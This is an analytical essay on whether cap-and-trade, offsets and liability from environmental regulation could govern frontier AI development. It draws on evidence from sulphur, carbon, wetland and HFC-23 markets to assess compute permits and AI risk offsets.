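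When harm rises steeply past a threshold, B″ is a very large negative number, so a fixed quantity has a very large advantage over a price. Weitzman wrote that it isn't worthwhile to "fool around" with prices in such cases. One of his examples is a river that is almost too polluted for swimming. Another is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Officials could offer a price per flight and attract the cheapest operators, but the rescue would fail if too few aircraft came.

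Carbon dioxide is closer to the opposite case. One year's emissions barely change the amount already in the atmosphere, so each tonne cut that year brings nearly the same benefit. Many economists prefer a carbon tax to tradable permits for that reason.

AI may be more like the river. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that models generally perform better when developers train them with more compute (computing power), but that performance occasionally improves suddenly. A sudden rise in danger is therefore plausible, though nobody knows at what level of compute it would happen. A cap would be the better choice in that case under Weitzman's formula, but officials can't use the formula to work out where to set it, and a cap above that level would not prevent the disaster.

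Weitzman also found that a fixed quantity does better than a fee when the costs and benefits of reducing a harm tend to rise together. That seems likely for AI, since a developer loses most by holding back its strongest model, which may also be its most dangerous. Under a fee, the developer would then be most willing to pay when compliance would prevent the most harm.

### Lead, sulphur and carbon

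*Lessons Learned from Three Decades of Experience with Cap-and-Trade* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2015) reviews seven of these markets. The earliest helped the United States remove lead from petrol. From 1982, a refinery that used less lead than the rules allowed earned credits that it could sell or, later in the programme, save. Each year, more than 60% of the lead that refineries added was associated with traded credits. Leaded petrol left the market faster than expected, and the EPA estimated that trading cut costs by about 20%.

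The best-known American market covered sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. In 1990 Congress decided to cap emissions from power stations at half of their 1980 level. Trading began in 1995 with the 263 most polluting generating units and expanded in 2000 to about 3,200. Emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, even though power stations generated 25% more electricity from coal. Instruments in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, firms owed a fine of $2,000 for each ton they emitted without an allowance, and nearly every firm complied.

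Estimates of how much the sulphur market saved range from 15% to 90%, depending on what rules they assume the government would otherwise have imposed. Some of the low cost was luck, because deregulation had made rail freight cheaper and eastern power stations could therefore afford low-sulphur coal from the West. The market had almost disappeared by 2010, after court decisions and new regulations made its allowances largely unnecessary. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, by Schmalensee and Stavins, concludes that a government can undo a market it has created.

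The European Union's carbon market opened in 2005. The price of an allowance passed €30 in early 2006, but officials had issued about 4% more allowances than firms needed for the first year. When this became clear in April, the price fell by about half in a week. Firms could not save the allowances for the next phase, so the price reached zero in 2007. A similar surplus developed in the north-eastern United States, where a recession and cheap natural gas pushed power stations' carbon emissions below the cap. Only a minimum auction price, $1.86 in 2010, kept those allowances from becoming almost worthless. In both places, a firm could comply while operating as it would have without the cap.

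The EU later tightened its cap. According to the European Environment Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions under the EU Emissions Trading System*, emissions from power stations and factories in the market fell by 51% between 2005 and 2024. They fell a little further in 2025, and The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises* reports that the market is on course for its 2030 target of a 62% cut. Part of the fall came from support for renewable energy and switching between fuels. In a 2023 study, the economist Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared plants inside the market with similar plants outside it, and estimated that the market had cut emissions by about 10% by 2012. This cut came in years when allowances were often cheap, but it is much smaller than the 51% fall.

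### Los Angeles in 2000 and 2001

The Los Angeles area opened a permit market called RECLAIM in 1993 to reduce nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, and added sulphur dioxide the next year. It covered about 350 power stations and industrial plants. Officials issued so many permits at first that, until 2000, firms held 40% to 60% more than they needed. A permit to emit a ton of nitrogen oxides cost between $500 and $1,000.

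The caps tightened just as California ran short of electricity in 2000. Power stations around Los Angeles had to run much more than planned, and they needed permits for the extra pollution. RECLAIM did not let firms save permits from one year to the next, so nobody had a reserve. The price rose above $60,000 a ton. A power station 100 tons short would have spent at most $100,000 on permits in a normal year, but now needed $6 million.

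Officials responded by suspending the power stations from the market and charging them about $15,000 for each excess ton. This replaced a fixed limit on total emissions with a fee for exceeding it. Permit prices had fallen below $2,000 by 2002, and all the power stations had rejoined the market by 2007.

Schmalensee and Stavins report that, over the longer run, emissions at RECLAIM's plants were about 20% lower than at comparable plants under conventional rules. But officials gave up the limit during the crisis, when it became expensive to keep, which is a bad sign for anyone who wants a cap to prevent crossing a dangerous threshold. Regulators of some later markets plan for this by releasing extra permits when the price passes a set level. That makes sense for carbon, where a few more tonnes do little additional harm, but above that price the cap no longer guarantees that emissions stay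 within a fixed total.

### Where the pollution ends up

A cap limits total emissions but not where they occur. If a town's dirtiest factory buys permits from factories a hundred miles away, people living beside it may breathe worse air than before, even though the region as a whole is cleaner.

Some environmentalists feared that sulphur trading would concentrate pollution in particular areas, but Schmalensee and Stavins conclude that it did not do so significantly. They reach the same conclusion about RECLAIM, which divided the region into two zones and prohibited trades that would have moved pollution upwind. The lead programme may have caused some temporary shifts in where people used leaded petrol.

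Evidence from California's carbon market, which opened in 2013, is more mixed. Carbon dioxide does no local harm, but plants that emit more of it usually emit more soot and smog-forming gases too. In 2018, the public health researcher Lara Cushing and colleagues found that about half of the regulated plants had increased their local emissions in the market's first years, and that the neighbourhoods around those plants tended to be poorer. The economists Danae Hernandez-Cortes and Kyle Meng later compared regulated plants with unregulated ones and found that the market had narrowed the gap in pollution between disadvantaged neighbourhoods and others. Their study is the better test of the market's effect, because emissions near many plants might have risen without trading.

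### Fining firms without selling them permits

A fine for emitting without a permit could undermine the cap. Suppose the fine is €100 a tonne and a shortage raises the permit price to €120. A firm that is 1,000 tonnes short would save €20,000 by paying the fine instead of buying permits. Other firms would do the same, and emissions would exceed the cap by the number of tonnes they paid fines on.

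The EU prevents this by making firms cover the shortfall as well as pay a fine. Under Article 16 of its emissions trading directive, a firm pays €100 for each missing allowance, an amount that now rises with inflation, and must still surrender the missing allowance the following year. If allowances still cost €120 then, each missing one costs the firm €220, so breaking the rule is more expensive than complying. The American sulphur law also required a firm to pay the $2,000 fine and give up an equal number of tons the next year. In the north-eastern carbon market, firms surrender three allowances for every one they lack, so the penalty rises with the allowance price.

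Few firms in Europe are fined. The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025) records that national authorities penalised 31 of 8,704 installations and 11 of 393 aircraft operators for excess emissions in 2024. Auction revenue that year implies an average price of about €65 per allowance, so the fine alone would have cost more than complying. This makes it hard to tell how much the make-good rule added to the deterrent. Authorities also publish the names of firms that fall short, and in most countries they check every installation's emissions report for completeness.

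The rule works because carbon dioxide accumulates slowly, so if a firm emits an extra tonne this year and one less next year, the two nearly cancel out. An AI developer that trains a model with more compute than its permits allow could give up the same amount next year, but that would not undo any danger the model posed in the meantime. The same is true of a model released before its assessment.

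### Permits for AI

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026), Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposed a version of cap and trade for training the most capable models. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute that developers may use for them in a given period. Developers would need permits for each unit of that compute and could trade them.

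The permits would be risk-weighted. Each developer would have a multiplier based on independent evaluators' findings about its safeguards and the chance that people will misuse its model. A developer with a multiplier of 2.0 would need two permits for each unit of compute, so it could save money by making its models safer. Officials would enforce the system with random audits and escalating penalties, and could spend the auction revenue on evaluating models in countries that cannot yet do so.

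Compute is attractive as a unit because cloud providers already meter and bill it, which Christoph compares to measuring emissions at a smokestack. But metering gives only the amount of compute, and the multiplier would depend on evaluators' judgment.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) instead want AI companies to use less energy, and hope to help smaller firms compete. Their system would cover only inference (running finished models for consumers). They leave out training because they think capping it would be harsh, unrealistic and damaging to research.

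Under the proposal, each company would receive A free allowances, where A = O × B × C. O is the amount of computing the company does, B is a benchmark for how much power each operation should take, and C is an adjustment that officials could use to reward clean energy or penalise earlier violations. A company that used less power per operation than the benchmark would have allowances left to sell.

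Bornstein and Bedi prove that, in their model, a company uses less computing when it can trade allowances. The company adds computing until the improvement in performance no longer justifies the cost. Trading raises that cost because the company cannot sell an allowance it uses. If allowances cost as much as the computing itself, the company uses about 29% less computing, under one simple assumption about how performance improves.

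However, the proof assumes that each company's allowances are fixed, while the formula gives a company more allowances as its computing grows. Total computing could therefore keep rising, and the extra allowances would partly cancel the incentive to use less. California's carbon market has a similar feature, which amounts to a production subsidy, for industries that face foreign competition.

This system would do little about catastrophic risk even if it worked perfectly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier lab's accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A cap on inference for consumers would not affect most of that spending, and it might even encourage the lab to move compute from customers to developing stronger models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026)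 proposes almost the reverse, requiring labs to use at least, say, 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, so that less is left for advancing their models.

### Two labs under a cap of 24

Suppose two labs under Christoph's system each want to train a model with 10 units of compute. The safer lab has a multiplier of 1.0 and needs 10 permits, while the riskier lab has a multiplier of 2.0 and needs 20. Together they need 30, but the regulator has issued only 24, giving 12 to each.

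| Response | Permits for the safer lab | Permits for the riskier lab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab changes its plans | 10 × 1.0 = 10 | 10 × 2.0 = 20 | 30 |
| The riskier lab improves its safeguards | 10 × 1.0 = 10 | 10 × 1.4 = 14 | 24 |
| The riskier lab trains less | 10 × 1.0 = 10 | 7 × 2.0 = 14 | 24 |
| The safer lab trains less | 4 × 1.0 = 4 | 10 × 2.0 = 20 | 24 |

The safer lab has two permits to spare. If the riskier lab buys them, it will have 14, so it could cut its multiplier to 1.4 or train with 7 units. It could also persuade the safer lab to train with 4 units instead of 10 and sell it six more permits.

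Which lab ends up with the permits depends on what each can earn from training. Suppose the safer lab needs one permit for each unit of training and the riskier lab needs two. If a unit is worth $100 million to the safer lab and $150 million to the riskier one, a permit is worth $100 million to the safer lab but only $75 million to the riskier one, so the safer lab will keep the permits it needs. But if a unit is worth $250 million to the riskier lab, a permit is worth $125 million to it, and it can outbid the safer lab. Training would then move from the safer lab to the riskier one. If these multipliers are right, the move does not increase total risk, and it puts the compute where it is most valuable.

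If the multipliers are wrong, the cap may achieve nothing. Suppose the riskier lab adds safeguards that satisfy the evaluators but do not reduce the danger. Its official multiplier falls to 1.4 while its true one stays at 2.0. The two labs surrender 24 permits, but the true risk is 30, the same as without a cap.

Trading can make the effect of an evaluation error worse. Suppose the riskier lab's true multiplier is 4.0, but evaluators put it at 2.0. Without trading, the lab could use its 12 permits to train with 6 units, creating a true risk of 24. If the safer lab also used all its permits, the total would be 36. With trading, the riskier lab can outbid the safer one, buy 8 permits and train with all 10 units. The true risk is then 40 from the riskier lab and 4 from the safer one, or 44 in total. The riskier lab buys more permits because the underestimate lets it train more with each one.

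Overestimating a lab's risk discourages useful work. If the true multiplier for the lab rated riskier is 1.0, that lab has to buy twice as many permits as it should, or give up training that is no more dangerous than its competitor's.

Christoph acknowledges that firms can game risk weights, and points out that bank regulators manage the same problem when they require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans. But a weight that is too low can lead banks to buy more of a risky asset. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American rules required $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home mortgages, and only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated securities made from mortgages. Banks bought large amounts of these securities, many of which turned out to be far riskier than their ratings implied.

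Labs would also have a strong reason to argue with evaluators. In the example, cutting the official multiplier from 2.0 to 1.4 saves 6 permits, worth $600 million if a permit costs $100 million, whether or not the model becomes any safer. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure anyone who assesses their risks, and thinks it would be difficult to build an institution that can resist. Similarly, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that if firms get tax relief for doing well on safety benchmarks, a firm may pass the formal test while changing little about the underlying risk.

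### Compute is not a pollutant

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but the harm a unit of compute can do depends on the model it trains, which may predict the weather or attack computer networks. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". They consider it useful for identifying models that deserve closer examination, but think officials should not use it directly to decide how much risk is acceptable.

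*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the best case for using compute anyway. More compute generally produces more capable and therefore more dangerous models. Officials can measure it before training starts, outsiders can verify it, and developers have trouble avoiding it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate risks well.

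These arguments support a rule that makes developers register large models much more strongly than they support a permit market. If officials use compute to decide who must register, an error causes unnecessary paperwork or leaves a model unregistered, but if they use it as the unit of a cap, the same error changes how much danger they permit. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell themselves say that rules restricting how companies deploy models would need careful analysis of costs and benefits. Weitzman's argument for fixing the quantity also assumes that officials can fix the quantity of whatever causes the harm, and a cap on compute does that only roughly.

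A cap on total compute also allows compute to be concentrated in one model, much like the local concentrations of pollution that worried environmentalists. In the example, the safer lab could buy all 24 permits and train a single model with 24 units, more than twice as much as either lab had planned. If danger depends mainly on the largest model, the cap would not prevent this danger. Officials could also limit each training run, much as RECLAIM restricted trades between zones. The essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes a hard cap on the computation used for any one neural network, which no developer could exceed by buying permits.

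Letting labs save permits would be risky. A lab that saved its permits for three years could use them all at once, perhaps just as models were becoming most dangerous. But without saving, the market would be exposed to price spikes like the one in Los Angeles. Saving also helped the sulphur market, where it encouraged early emissions cuts and accounted for more than half of the cost savings.

### Better algorithms, smaller runs and few traders

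Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency triples in a year, a cap of 24 units allows as much capability as 72 units did a year earlier, so officials would have to cut the cap by two-thirds to keep the permitted capability the same. *Certified Safe* (2024) forecast that a model that cost more than $150 million to train would cost $1 million to reproduce by 2028, because of falling costs and growing computing power. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) raises the same difficulty for a tax on computation, since a company that needs half as much computation for the same output pays half as much tax.

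Officials could lower a compute cap as algorithms improve, just as carbon caps fall over time. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring models' capabilities regularly and adjusting limits on compute to match. But carbon regulators can announce reductions years ahead, while nobody can predict when a breakthrough in AI research will come. Cuts in a compute cap would therefore often come late, or surprise developers that had bought chips expecting to use them. Even a modest slowdown may require a large cut. In Gan's baseline model, halving the compute for developing stronger models slows progress by only about 29%.

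Developers might also divide a large training run into pieces that each fall below the threshold for needing permits, which Christoph names as one of the main design problems. Officials could respond by adding together all the compute a company uses on related models, and experience with the sulphur market suggests covering nearly every significant source. Moving abroad is harder to prevent. In the north-eastern carbon market, one study estimated that up to half of the emissions reduction could be lost if states imported more electricity from Pennsylvania, which was outside the market. A lab can likewise rent computers in another country and bring back a model that is just as dangerous. Christoph hopes that groups of countries will recognise one another's audits, but this would help only if the countries with the most chips joined.

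The shortage of traders may be the hardest problem to fix. Europe's carbon market covers thousands of firms, but Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that only a few companies can train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. In such a small market, a rich lab could buy extra permits just to stop a competitor from training. Officials could limit how many permits each lab may hold, but that would also reduce the trading that is supposed to make the system cheap. If the labs use similar chips and methods, their costs of cutting back may also be similar, so there would be less to gain from trade.

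Christoph argues that these are reasons to design the system carefully rather than abandon it, because "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". That may be true if the alternative is no limit on training, but officials could instead give each lab a fixed limit that it cannot sell. With only a few labs, banning trade would sacrifice little of the savings that make trading worthwhile in pollution markets. It would also prevent a lab whose risks officials had underestimated from buying its competitors' allowances.

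## Paying to reduce risk somewhere else

A firm that buys a permit relies on another firm under the same cap to emit less, and officials can check both firms' emissions against a fixed total. An offset usually comes from outside the cap. For example, a power station that is 1,000 tonnes over its limit might pay a landfill that no climate law covers to burn methane that would otherwise escape. Officials can measure what the landfill emits now, but they have to estimate what it would have emitted without the payment.

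The payment makes up for the power station's extra emissions only if four things are true. The baseline, meaning the landfill's emissions without the project, must be correct. The project must have additionality, meaning it would not have happened without the payment. If a local rule already required the landfill to burn its methane, the power station has paid for nothing. The reduction must be permanent, which is less certain for a forest that may burn down than for methane that has already been burned. The reduction must also be equivalent to the harm it offsets. Carbon offsets meet this condition more easily than most other offsets, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from.

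Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, put the first two conditions into a formula for the share of credits that reflect real reductions:

share = A × (B − P − L) / C

B is the baseline, P is what the project still emits, and L is leakage, the emissions that the project pushes elsewhere. A runs from 0 (the project would have happened anyway) to 1 (it would not), and C is the number of credits. Suppose the landfill claims a baseline of 1,500 tonnes, emits 500 and receives 1,000 credits. If its true baseline was 1,200 and 100 tonnes leaked, the real reduction is 600. If there was also an even chance that it would have burned the gas anyway, A is 0.5 and the expected reduction is 300. These three errors, all fairly ordinary, leave 70% of the power station's excess emissions uncovered.

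### What carbon credits have delivered

Probst and colleagues searched about 65,000 academic papers for studies that compared carbon projects with a credible estimate of what would have happened without them. They found 14 such studies, covering 2,346 projects and 972 million carbon credits, about a fifth of all credits issued worldwide. They estimate that 812 million of these credits did not represent real reductions and only about one in six did.

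| Type of project | Share of credits that were real | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | 0% | Companies would have built the wind farms anyway |
| Forest management in the US | 0% | Owners enrolled land that they already logged lightly |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Sellers overstated how much fuel the stoves saved |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial gas | 16% | Plants made more of the gas |
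| Preventing deforestation | 25% | Sellers exaggerated how much forest was at risk |
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial gas | 68% | Plants made more of the gas |

Wind farms earn most of their money from electricity, so a little extra from credits seldom decides whether a company builds one. In the American forests, California's rules often set the baseline at the regional average, so owners whose land already held more carbon than average could collect credits without changing anything. A randomised trial in India gave efficient cookstoves to 96 of 187 households. Firewood use did not fall significantly, and 40% of the households with new stoves kept using the old ones too.

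A zero in the table means that studies found no statistically significant reduction, which does not prove that there was none. The figures for industrial gases come from only a handful of plants. When two research teams assessed the same 26 forest projects, one put the real share at 10.5% and the other at 18.5%, and their results for individual projects were only moderately correlated. Both figures are bad for buyers, but the disagreement shows how hard it is to estimate a baseline, even for forests.

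The formula also leaves out permanence. A separate study of 57 forestry projects found that sellers had received, on average, 26.5% more credits than a proper allowance for fire and similar risks would justify.

### Making a gas in order to destroy it

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant. The Clean Development Mechanism lets rich countries use credits from projects in developing ones. Because HFC-23 warms the planet so strongly, a plant earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroyed. The campaign group EIA (2010) put the cost of destruction at €0.17 per credit and noted that credits could sell for up to 70 times as much. At the highest price, destroying one tonne cost about €2,000 and brought in about €140,000.

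A plant can influence how much HFC-23 it makes. If it produces 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year, letting the by-product rise from 2% to 3% of that amount gives it 100 more tonnes to destroy and could earn it almost €14 million more. The rules capped the credits each plant could earn, but a plant below its cap still gained by making more HFC-23. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. One plant sharply cut or stopped refrigerant production once it had earned all the credits available for the period.

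Similarly, under a sister scheme in Russia, waste SF6 at one plant rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9% once the plant could earn credits, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Schneider estimated that Russian plants received between 28 and 33 million extra credits. The plants destroyed the additional gas, so it did no direct harm. The damage came from the buyers, who could use the credits instead of cutting their own emissions, as Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* explains.

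The most notorious type of offset did best in the review because plants had no business reason to destroy HFC-23 unless someone paid them, so much of the reduction was additional. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, go further and argue that 12 projects in China and Mexico probably did no net harm, because cautious baselines meant that plants also destroyed gas for which they got no credit. In the paper's central estimate, 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 earned undeserved credits and 5,941 tonnes went uncredited. But the result depends on what the plants would have done without credits. The projects raised emissions by the equivalent of about 118 million tonnes of carbon dioxide if the plants would have gradually installed equipment to destroy the gas anyway, but cut them by 503 million tonnes if none would have installed it.

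Stricter baselines would help, but *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel 2011), a comment on Schneider's article, argues that officials may be unable to refuse credits even when they know the baseline. Suppose a company can earn $10 million from a clean project or $8 million from a chemical plant. The plant would emit 100,000 tonnes, or 10,000 with a filter costing $1 million. Officials announce that such plants will get no credits. If the company builds the plant anyway, it has no reason to buy the filter without credits, so officials must either issue 90,000 credits or let it emit the full 100,000 tonnes. They issue the credits, and at $50 each the company makes $11.5 million after buying the filter. Because the company expected this, it never seriously considered the clean project.

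The same could happen with AI. A developer that has already trained a dangerous model could ask for credit for adding safeguards, and officials might well prefer granting it to seeing the model released without them. Calel suggests either a regulator that can commit to refusing credit or a public fund that pays for the filters directly. Munnings and colleagues also favour direct funding, since installing the equipment at a plant cost only about $13.6 million.

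### Wetlands

American wetlands law does more to ensure that the offset matches the damage. A builder generally needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill in a wetland, and must first avoid whatever damage they can and minimise the rest. They can then compensate for the remaining damage by buying credits from a mitigation bank, usually a company that has restored wetland in the same river basin. Officials approve each bank, release its credits in stages as plants and water levels recover, and require legal protection for the land and money for its upkeep.

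Officials judge site by site what counts as equivalent. In a typical scoring system, a healthy wetland might score 0.8 per acre, so filling 10 acres destroys 8 units. If restoration raises drained farmland from 0.2 to 0.6, each acre gains 0.4 units and the builder must pay to restore 20 acres. Baselines are easier to establish than for carbon, because a drained field is visibly not a wetland.

The results are still disappointing. In 2012 the ecologist David Moreno-Mateos and colleagues reviewed 621 restored or created wetlands. Even after many decades, their plant and animal life remained on average about 26% below that of natural wetlands, and functions such as storing carbon in the soil about 23% below. The economists Daniel Aronoff and Will Rafey studied Florida's wetland banks and found that trading produced $2.2 billion in private gains between 1995 and 2018. But it also moved wetlands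 away from places where they had protected people from floods, a harm that the scores didn't include even though hydrologists know how to measure it. A charge that reflected local flood risk would have prevented $1.3 billion in damage and kept more than two-thirds of the gains.

### Projects in place of part of a fine

US environmental officials have also let violators reduce a fine by paying for a project that benefits the public, such as restoring a polluted stream. Under the *2015 Update to the EPA Supplemental Environmental Projects Policy* (Giles, 2015), the violator must still obey the law, repair the harm where it can, and pay a fine. That fine must at least equal the violator's gain from the violation plus 10% of the amount added for seriousness, or 25% of the amount added for seriousness, whichever is greater.

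Suppose a firm gained $1 million from a violation and the EPA added $2 million for seriousness, making the ordinary fine $3 million. A project could cut that fine to no less than $1.2 million. Each dollar spent on a project reduced the fine by at most 80 cents, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Ends Use of SEPs in Resolving Violations of Environmental Law*. To save the full $1.8 million, the firm would have to spend at least $2.25 million on the project. Including the remaining fine, it would pay at least $3.45 million, which is $450,000 more than the ordinary fine, though it might gain some goodwill in the neighbourhood.

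Several of the EPA's conditions amount to tests of whether the firm would have done the project anyway. The law must not already require the project, and the firm must not expect to profit from it within five years. Large companies get no credit for auditing their own compliance, because most of them already do. The EPA also refuses cash donations and contributions to university research, and holds the firm responsible for finishing the work.

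The first Trump administration ended these projects, the Biden administration brought them back in 2022, and the Justice Department barred them again on 5 February 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *DOJ Prohibited Supplemental Environmental Projects (SEPs)* (2025). Opponents object that the projects give outside groups money that should go to the Treasury. States can still accept them, and California often does, according to Crowell & Moring's *Is there a Role Anymore for Supplemental Environmental Projects* (2025). If California adopted the practice for SB 53, a developer might pay for independent testing of its models as part of a settlement. Under the EPA's conditions, a grant to a university safety laboratory would not qualify.

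### Proposals that come close to AI offsets

No legislature seems to have considered letting a developer skip a safety requirement by reducing AI risk somewhere else. The idea comes up mainly in online debates among people who worry about AI. Some have suggested that employees of AI companies make up for their work by donating from about a tenth of their salary to all of it to safety groups. Critics reply that an employee who trusts a lab's approach to safety will probably donate to groups with the same approach, so a single mistaken belief could undermine both the work and the donations.

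Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a 25% tax credit for frontier developers that spend more on security and safety research than they did the year before and publish their findings (ARI, 2025). The credit is a subsidy and excuses nobody from a duty, but its spending condition is an additionality test. The test is weak for this industry because a lab whose whole research budget doubles every year would pass it without changing its plans.

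A safety fund would come closer to an offset if paying into it relaxed a developer's duties. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pool money for outside assessments, which would at least keep each company from choosing and paying its own assessor. Companies could also earn credit for sharing safety tools, but this would often reward them for what they already do. Anthropic, for example, published Petri, a tool that tests models for misbehaviour, in 2025 without any such credit.

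*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a different trade. Developers that volunteer for certification by private bodies, under government oversight, would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Certification concerns the developer's own conduct, so the public gets some safety from the same company that gains the protection, whereas with an offset the safety might come from anywhere.

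Any scheme that rewards safety research also needs a definition of safety research. Gan notes that such research is hard to tell apart from capability research and can itself make models more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people. An official in 2021 could reasonably have given a developer credit for that work, and people still disagree about whether it made the world safer. Proposals to set a minimum share of compute for reducing risk face the same difficulty.

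### Cancelling a 0.2% risk

Suppose releasing a model adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a global catastrophe, and the developer offers to fund outside research that its advisers say will remove 0.2 points. If both estimates are right, the release adds no net risk. The table shows what happens if they are wrong, including a case in which the research delivers one-sixth of the promised reduction, as carbon credits did.

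| True risk added | True risk removed | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 0 |
| 0.1 points | 0.2 points | −0.1 points |
| 0.2 points | 0.03 points | +0.17 points |
| 0.6 points | 0.2 points | +0.4 points |
| 0.6 points | 0.03 points | +0.57 points |

The risk a developer adds and the risk it pays to remove cancel out only if the estimates of both are right, or wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Matching errors are unlikely, because the developer gains from a low estimate of the risk it adds and a high estimate of the risk it removes. The second estimate also depends on how dangerous AI is overall. In Gan's model, the same sacrifice by customers to fund safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe by 24 percentage points if that chance started at 75%, but by only 11 if it started at 25%. Experts disagree about the starting chance by more than the 50 points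 between those two figures.

If the model causes no catastrophe, officials still won't know whether the risk was 0.2% or 0.6%, because a catastrophe was unlikely either way. They would need about 1,500 similar releases without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk of each was below 0.2%. Testing the offset would be even harder, because a standard trial would need nearly 12,000 releases in each group to reliably distinguish a risk of 0.4% from one of 0.2%. Officials should expect about 70 catastrophes during such a trial.

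Engineers can estimate the probability of a rare disaster before one happens. For a nuclear reactor, they list the ways in which pumps and valves could fail, measure how often each part fails, and combine the results. This works fairly well because they know most of the parts. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AI system might cause a catastrophe. Researchers could show that a new method raises the share of dangerous requests a model refuses from 90% to 99%. That would be useful to know, but they would still have to guess how much it reduces the probability of a catastrophe.

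The trade is worse because the release adds risk immediately, while the research may take years to help. A method that works on today's models may also fail on later ones. AI offsets might improve on wetland banks only in their fairness to people in different places, since a global catastrophe would threaten those near the offset as much as everyone else.

### Whether good deeds license bad ones

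Offsets might also change how people behave after they pay. Psychologists call it moral licensing when someone who has done a good deed feels freer to do a bad one. In 2009 Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues asked students to write about themselves using either positive words such as "generous" or negative words such as "greedy". Students given the positive words then donated an average of $1.07 to charity, compared with $5.30 for those given the negative words, but only 46 students took part.

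In 2014, Irene Blanken and colleagues reported three failed attempts to reproduce this result. A year later they combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found a modest average effect, about 0.31 standard deviations. But journals tend to publish positive results. In 2019, Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in two ways. One correction reduced the effect to 0.18, and the other left no effect.

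Field studies are more relevant to offsets. Matthew Harding and David Rapson found that Californian households used 1% to 3% more electricity after joining a scheme that promised to offset all their emissions. An increase that small would barely matter if the offsets were real. In an experiment by John List and Fatemeh Momeni, online workers were more likely to shirk when their employer gave to charity on their behalf. Neither study involved executives deciding whether to release a product, so licensing is only a plausible worry about AI companies.

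A lab could also take more risk without feeling licensed to do so. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a model in which better safety research makes advanced AI less dangerous to build, and the lab responds by building something more capable. In the extreme case where the lab's staff think a future without AI would be as bad as a catastrophe caused by it, the extra capability cancels all of the research's benefit. Most labs presumably care more about survival than that, but even a partial response would mean the offset reduces risk by less than its sellers claim.

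### Energy and water

The case for offsets in AI is strongest for the resources that data centres consume. Christoph, who concedes that questionable offsets harmed carbon markets, cites an estimate that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and could use more than 945 by 2030. Meters measure this consumption and can also measure much of what an offset delivers.

How much an offset cuts emissions depends on its terms. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. Its owner could pay for a new solar farm that produces the same amount on average, but the data centre would still run partly on gas at night. Qingyu Xu and colleagues at Princeton modelled such purchases and found that matching consumption over a whole year did little to cut emissions, while matching it hour by hour cut them substantially. A regulator could require hourly matching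 and check it against meter readings, but it would still have to ask whether someone would have built the solar farm without the payment.

Water savings also have to be local. If a data centre takes a million cubic metres a year from a river, its owner might pay to line leaking irrigation canals in the same basin. Saving water in a wetter region would not help the people downstream. Even within the basin, some of the leaked water may have been refilling wells that neighbours use. But hydrologists can measure river flows and water levels in wells. If lining the canals saves only 700,000 cubic metres, officials can find out within a year or so and make the company supply the other 300,000.

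## Paying for harm after it happens

An offset requires officials to estimate a firm's harm in advance, whereas under liability law a court assesses the harm after it happens. The firm can go ahead without asking anyone, but if it hurts people, the court works out what they lost and orders the firm to pay them. Under strict liability these damages are a price, since the firm owes them however careful it was.

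Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that makes payments for businesses, and each year there is a 10% chance that a fault will cost other people $50 million. The expected harm is $5 million a year. A filter costing $1 million a year would cut the chance to 4% and save the developer $3 million in expected damages, so the developer buys it. A second $1 million filter would cut the chance only to 3%, saving $500,000, so the developer doesn't buy it. That is also the right choice for society, because the second filter costs more than the harm it would prevent.

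*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the general result. A firm that pays for both its care and the harm it causes chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm. This sum is also the cost to society, so the firm takes every precaution that is worth its cost. The court only has to measure the harm and doesn't need to know anything about filters.

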